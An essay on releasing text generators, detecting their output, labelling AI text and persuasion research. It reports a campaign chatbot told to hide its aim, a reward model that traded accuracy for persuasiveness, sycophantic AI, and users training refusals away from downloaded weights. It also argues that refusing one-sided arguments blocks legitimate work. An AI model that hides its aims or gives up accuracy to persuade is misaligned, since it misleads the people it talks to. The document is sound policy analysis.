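In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned in those nine months. OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but the talk had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had started writing code to do it. This is decent evidence about amateurs and small-time spammers, but little evidence about states, which don't plan operations on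 public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

Researchers at Cornell University tested how credible people found GPT-2's fake news stories, using the most readable ones from each version. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The 774-million and 1.5-billion versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to real New York Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picked stories, the increase from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters again made less difference than the increase from 355 million to 774 million. The 774-million version, which OpenAI had released by August, already had most of the gain in credibility, so holding back the largest version until November probably prevented little misuse.

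At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and it learned to produce text consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed nearly all of this text, but it flagged a small percentage while almost never accusing a human writer. That can be enough to expose a network. If a detector flags 1% of machine-written posts, the chance that it flags at least one of 200 is

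1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

This works only if false alarms are much rarer than 1%, since 200 posts by real residents would otherwise raise suspicion just as often.

OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. Its accuracy exceeded 90% only for texts of roughly 70 words or more, which is longer than most of Arg-CTRL's sentences. In May, OpenAI had published sample outputs from all four versions, so outsiders could train detectors on the largest model's text six months before anyone could download the model. This is good evidence that a developer can help detection researchers without releasing weights.

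The delay in releasing GPT-2 could not last, because others could build similar models. Two master's students at Brown University built one and published it, partly to show how easy this was. A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that keeping GPT-2 secret was no longer workable, since anyone motivated enough could reproduce it.

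Some researchers accused OpenAI of withholding the model to create hype. Leins and colleagues call OpenAI's study of the consequences commendable, but point out that it was voluntary and that many organisations could not afford to do the same. A developer also chooses who tests its model early, and testers may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the testers instead.

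### CTRL at once

Keskar and colleagues released CTRL in September 2019 without this delay. They published every version they had trained, including what was then the largest publicly released language model. They argued that science depends on openness and on others being able to repeat the work.

Experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, reviewed the release beforehand, and the team worked through scenarios of malicious use. The download came with a code of conduct, which the team admitted had no legal force, and a request that users email them about what they were doing with the model. The review could in principle have stopped the release, but none of these precautions could stop someone from misusing the model after downloading it.

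Schiller and colleagues used CTRL's weights to build Arg-CTRL within about seven months of the release, and a campaigner could have done the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, changed his defence of such releases. He first criticised OpenAI's caution, arguing that these models were not dangerous. When he later justified publishing CTRL, he argued that because the models were dangerous, researchers needed access to them to build defences. Anyone who favours publishing whether or not a model is dangerous needs some other test of when publication would be a mistake.

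### Grover as its own detector

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) offers evidence that publishing Grover, a model that writes fake news, would help defenders. Grover works much like a generator with control codes. A user supplies a website, date, author and headline, and Grover writes the article. Human raters gave articles from propaganda sites an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten them.

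The researchers argued that secrecy would not keep a tool like Grover from adversaries, because training its largest version had cost only about $25,000, plus $10,000 to collect the data. They also found that Grover was the best detector of its own articles. When adapted to tell them from human ones, the largest version was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best detector built from another model. The researchers concluded that keeping generators private would leave people with little defence.

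More than half of that lead came from size. The largest Grover had about four times as many parameters as the biggest rival, and a Grover of the rival's size was right only 79.5% of the time. OpenAI also got a partly contrary result with GPT-2. It built its best detector from RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and that detector beat others of similar size built from GPT-2 itself. A defender therefore needs a strong model and samples of the generator's output, but not necessarily the generator.

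Publishing a detector can also help attackers, who can use it to discard the articles it detects. When the Grover team tried this, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on many of them. The team at first gave the largest version of Grover only to researchers who asked by email, then released it to everyone several months later.

### Attackers, defenders and the missing patch

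Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing research gives more help to people who would misuse it or to those who would prevent the misuse. They leave out the other benefits of science, so their answer is only one part of deciding whether to publish.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. An expert team doesn't need the code and someone who can't run a program can't use it, so publication matters most to people who can run the code but couldn't have developed it themselves. For Arg-CTRL in 2021, that group might have included a public relations firm with one good programmer. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the threat, whether an effective defence exists, and how easily they can spread it.

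Publication usually does well on these tests when research reveals a software flaw. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher discovered how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a method of attack leads to 20% more attacks. It also leads to a defence that reaches a share a of the possible victims and prevents a share d of the harm to each. The total harm is then multiplied by

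1.2 × (1 − a × d).

If a software patch reaches 90% of computers and works perfectly, publication cuts the harm to 0.12 times what it would otherwise be. If a course on resisting generated arguments reaches 5% of voters and halves the effect on them, publication raises the harm to 1.17 times what it would otherwise be. The course would have to reach a third of all voters to keep publication from increasing the harm.

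Nobody can patch people's susceptibility to persuasion the way they would patch a software flaw, and removing it completely would be undesirable. People change their minds when someone gives them relevant facts, which is how the debunking conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Someone immune to fluent, well-supported arguments would also be immune to correction. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The trick exploited people's ability to recognise one another by voice, an ability they can't do without.

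Defenders have some protections that don't involve the audience. Social media companies look at how many accounts share an internet address, how quickly they post and whom they are connected to. An agency can contact the people named as authors on the comments it receives. But none of these methods requires a copy of the generator, so they are weak reasons to publish one.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse more often than publishing software flaws does. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want everyone in their field to make. This would keep a long series of releases, each small on its own, from escaping scrutiny.

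### Who decides what is true

A developer can release a generator and still restrict what it writes. Instructing GPT-4o to argue only with accurate claims made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But someone would have to judge what is accurate to apply such a rule to every generator.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Arg-CTRL's statement that spent fuel rods are not very radioactive would count as a negligent falsehood today, because any current general model can recognise the error.

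The standard doesn't depend on what the system believes, because if a rule banned only statements that a model disbelieved, a model that gained from a falsehood could pass by coming to believe it. The standard also doesn't require proof of harm, since it would be hard to show that one sentence changed a voter's decision. Evans and colleagues suggest that some institutions could certify systems before release and others could rule on disputed statements afterwards.

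They acknowledge the main objection, which is that whoever controls those institutions could use them for censorship or propaganda, and that an official view of the truth could become impossible to correct. They would therefore target only egregious falsehoods, let AI systems propose unconventional theories, and avoid binding adjudicators closely to earlier rulings.

These limits make the proposal safer but narrower. Three true statements about Army experiments, cloud seeding and aluminium in rainwater would pass, even if someone arranged them to suggest that the government is spraying people. The claim that school uniforms suppress individuality is largely a matter of values, so an adjudicator could not call it true or false. The standard would work best against invented statistics and forged quotations, which are also the easiest to agree are false.

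Evans and colleagues also warned that training a system on results such as clicks could teach it falsehoods that improve those results, without its developers noticing. The reward model that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built in 2025 is a mild example. It ranked replies only by how persuasive they would be, and the replies became slightly less accurate. A developer who trains a model this way should measure its accuracy as well as its persuasiveness.

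### Refusing to argue one side

Making a model refuse requests for one-sided arguments would prevent very little misuse, because a campaigner could request both sides and delete one. This would mainly inconvenience people with a good reason to request one side, such as a barrister, a student assigned a side in a debate, or a tenants' group writing to its landlord.

Refusals would also hurt small organisations more than large ones. A large campaign that met a refusal could hire writers or run an open-weight model on its own computers, while a residents' association might give up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

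Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. GPT-5.2's reluctance to promote conspiracy theories is fairly easy to defend, since nearly all of them were false, but it would be much harder to defend a model that argued for only one side on abortion.

It would be better to train models to refuse requests that involve deception about who is speaking. A model can write a strong letter against a power station for someone who lives nearby, but refuse to write 200 letters from residents who don't exist. This would restrict honest advocates very little. A campaigner could hide the plan by requesting the letters one at a time, though a developer that runs the model through its own interface might notice the pattern. If the model is downloaded, the developer can't see the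 requests, and the user could train the refusal away.

Showing both sides by default is a milder measure. If a user asked whether a town should accept the power station, an assistant would give arguments for and against, but it would still write a speech for one side on request. This helps people who didn't mean to ask for a one-sided answer, but it doesn't hinder campaigners, who will ask for one.

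### Do labels make AI less persuasive?

Labelling text as AI-generated leaves the argument available and lets readers judge it for themselves. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each person read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about who wrote it.

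The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (margin of error about 1.8), even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. But the researchers called the model an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines, and they chose policies on which few people hold firm views.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when researchers attributed them to AI instead of a human. This doesn't contradict Gallegos and colleagues, who measured changes of opinion. People may think less of an argument because a machine wrote it and still change their minds after reading it.

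A label might matter more in a conversation. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* with 1,500 British adults in July 2026, the week before EU rules on chatbots took effect. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign and had instructions not to reveal its goal. The researchers varied only what people saw around the chat.

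| What participants saw | Rise in support for the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points. Almost everyone in the group without a label already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave participants little new information. It could still be useful on social media, where readers often can't tell whether an AI wrote what they are reading.

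Adding the instructions halved the effect, and the reduction appeared across all 60 policies in the experiment. From them, participants learned which side the chatbot would take, that it would use facts and evidence, and that the campaign had told it to hide its aim. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties for it.

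Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested these disclosures together, so they can't tell which one reduced persuasion. Disclosing the instruction to hide the aim may have mattered most, because it made the campaign look dishonest. This could help explain why Costello and colleagues detected no loss of persuasion when they announced only what their model would try to do. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, and might lose less persuasive power.

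Warnings don't always reduce an AI's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels disclosed that an AI tends to tell users what they want to hear. The labels slightly lowered people's trust in the AI but had little effect on whether they followed its advice. People may find it harder to resist a source that agrees with them than one that wants to change their view.

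### What labels cost

Disclosure that makes generated arguments less persuasive may weaken good arguments as well as bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far opinions moved, not whether people became better at rejecting false claims. A health service that uses a chatbot to correct a vaccine myth might lose as much persuasive power as a campaign that spreads the myth, and the health service would be more likely to comply with a disclosure rule.

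*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports some evidence from health messages that disclosing AI use has a drawback. In an experiment with 1,500 people, those who knew from the start that AI had generated a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. But if people found out later, they lost a good deal of trust in the source.

A label can even make readers worse at judging what is true. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false social media posts about science more credible and accurate ones less so. One experiment doesn't show that this effect is common, but an AI label might fail to help readers because it doesn't indicate whether the text is true.

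### Company frameworks and EU rules

The large AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four main risks to track. OpenAI removed it from the April 2025 version and chose to deal with persuasion through its terms of use, which restricted political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations like those behind its threat reports.

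Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe, large-scale harm. OpenAI concentrates on what users do, while Google DeepMind also tests what a model can do. Testing before release matters more if a company plans to publish the weights, because it can't investigate or exclude users afterwards.

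The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. Focusing on the most powerful models makes sense for many dangers, but less for persuasion. The small model that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made more persuasive with a reward model is far below the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk.

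Article 50 of the AI Act has required labelling in the EU since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), publishers must clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Users must also be told when they are talking to a chatbot. A voluntary code that the Commission published in June gives companies practical steps for complying.

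The duty to label text applies only to content that has had no human review or editorial control, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026). A newspaper can therefore leave the label off an AI-assisted article if an editor checks it and takes responsibility for it, which is reasonable. But the exception is wide enough that a political group could also have someone approve each generated article and publish a one-sided series without labels. Covert operators will ignore the duty altogether.

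The law requires chatbots to give the kind of disclosure that made no difference in the British experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to be labelled as political and to name their sponsor. A campaign's chatbot would then also have to disclose its aim and instructions. Regulators would need a way to check these disclosures, because a campaign could publish harmless instructions and run the chatbot on others.

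The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This ban is unlikely to cover a generator that supplies a true but one-sided argument to a user who asked for one.

### What persuasion researchers publish

Experiments that measure persuasion produce instructions and data that a campaigner could use, so the researchers who run them also have to decide what to release, and they have made different choices.

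Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code, the data behind their results and 24 example conversations from their contest between models and human persuaders. They withheld the thousands of other transcripts because the UK AI Security Institute does not allow its researchers to share them with outsiders. This is because participants often mention personal details, and because someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts labelled with how much each person's opinion changed.

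That second concern is realistic, because several of the same researchers had already trained their 2025 reward model on conversations of this kind. But without the transcripts, outsiders can't fully check whether the automatic fact-checker rated the claims correctly, or look for explanations of the models' success that the researchers missed.

Costello and colleagues were more open with their experiments on conspiracy theories. They made the conversations public online, including those in which a model argued for a theory, and published the exact instructions they gave the models. Readers can see how a model misleads people with true statements, but a propagandist can copy the arguments. The extra risk is probably small, since most of the models they tested would write such arguments on request. They also used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, trained by the research organisation FAR.AI.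 Releasing it would also have added little to this risk, because the standard version promoted the theories just as readily.

Instructions are less useful to an attacker than transcripts, because even the best instruction helped only modestly in the 2025 experiments and, on average, did not help newer models at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who were not involved in the original research, used the published instruction to test which disclosures weaken a persuasive chatbot.
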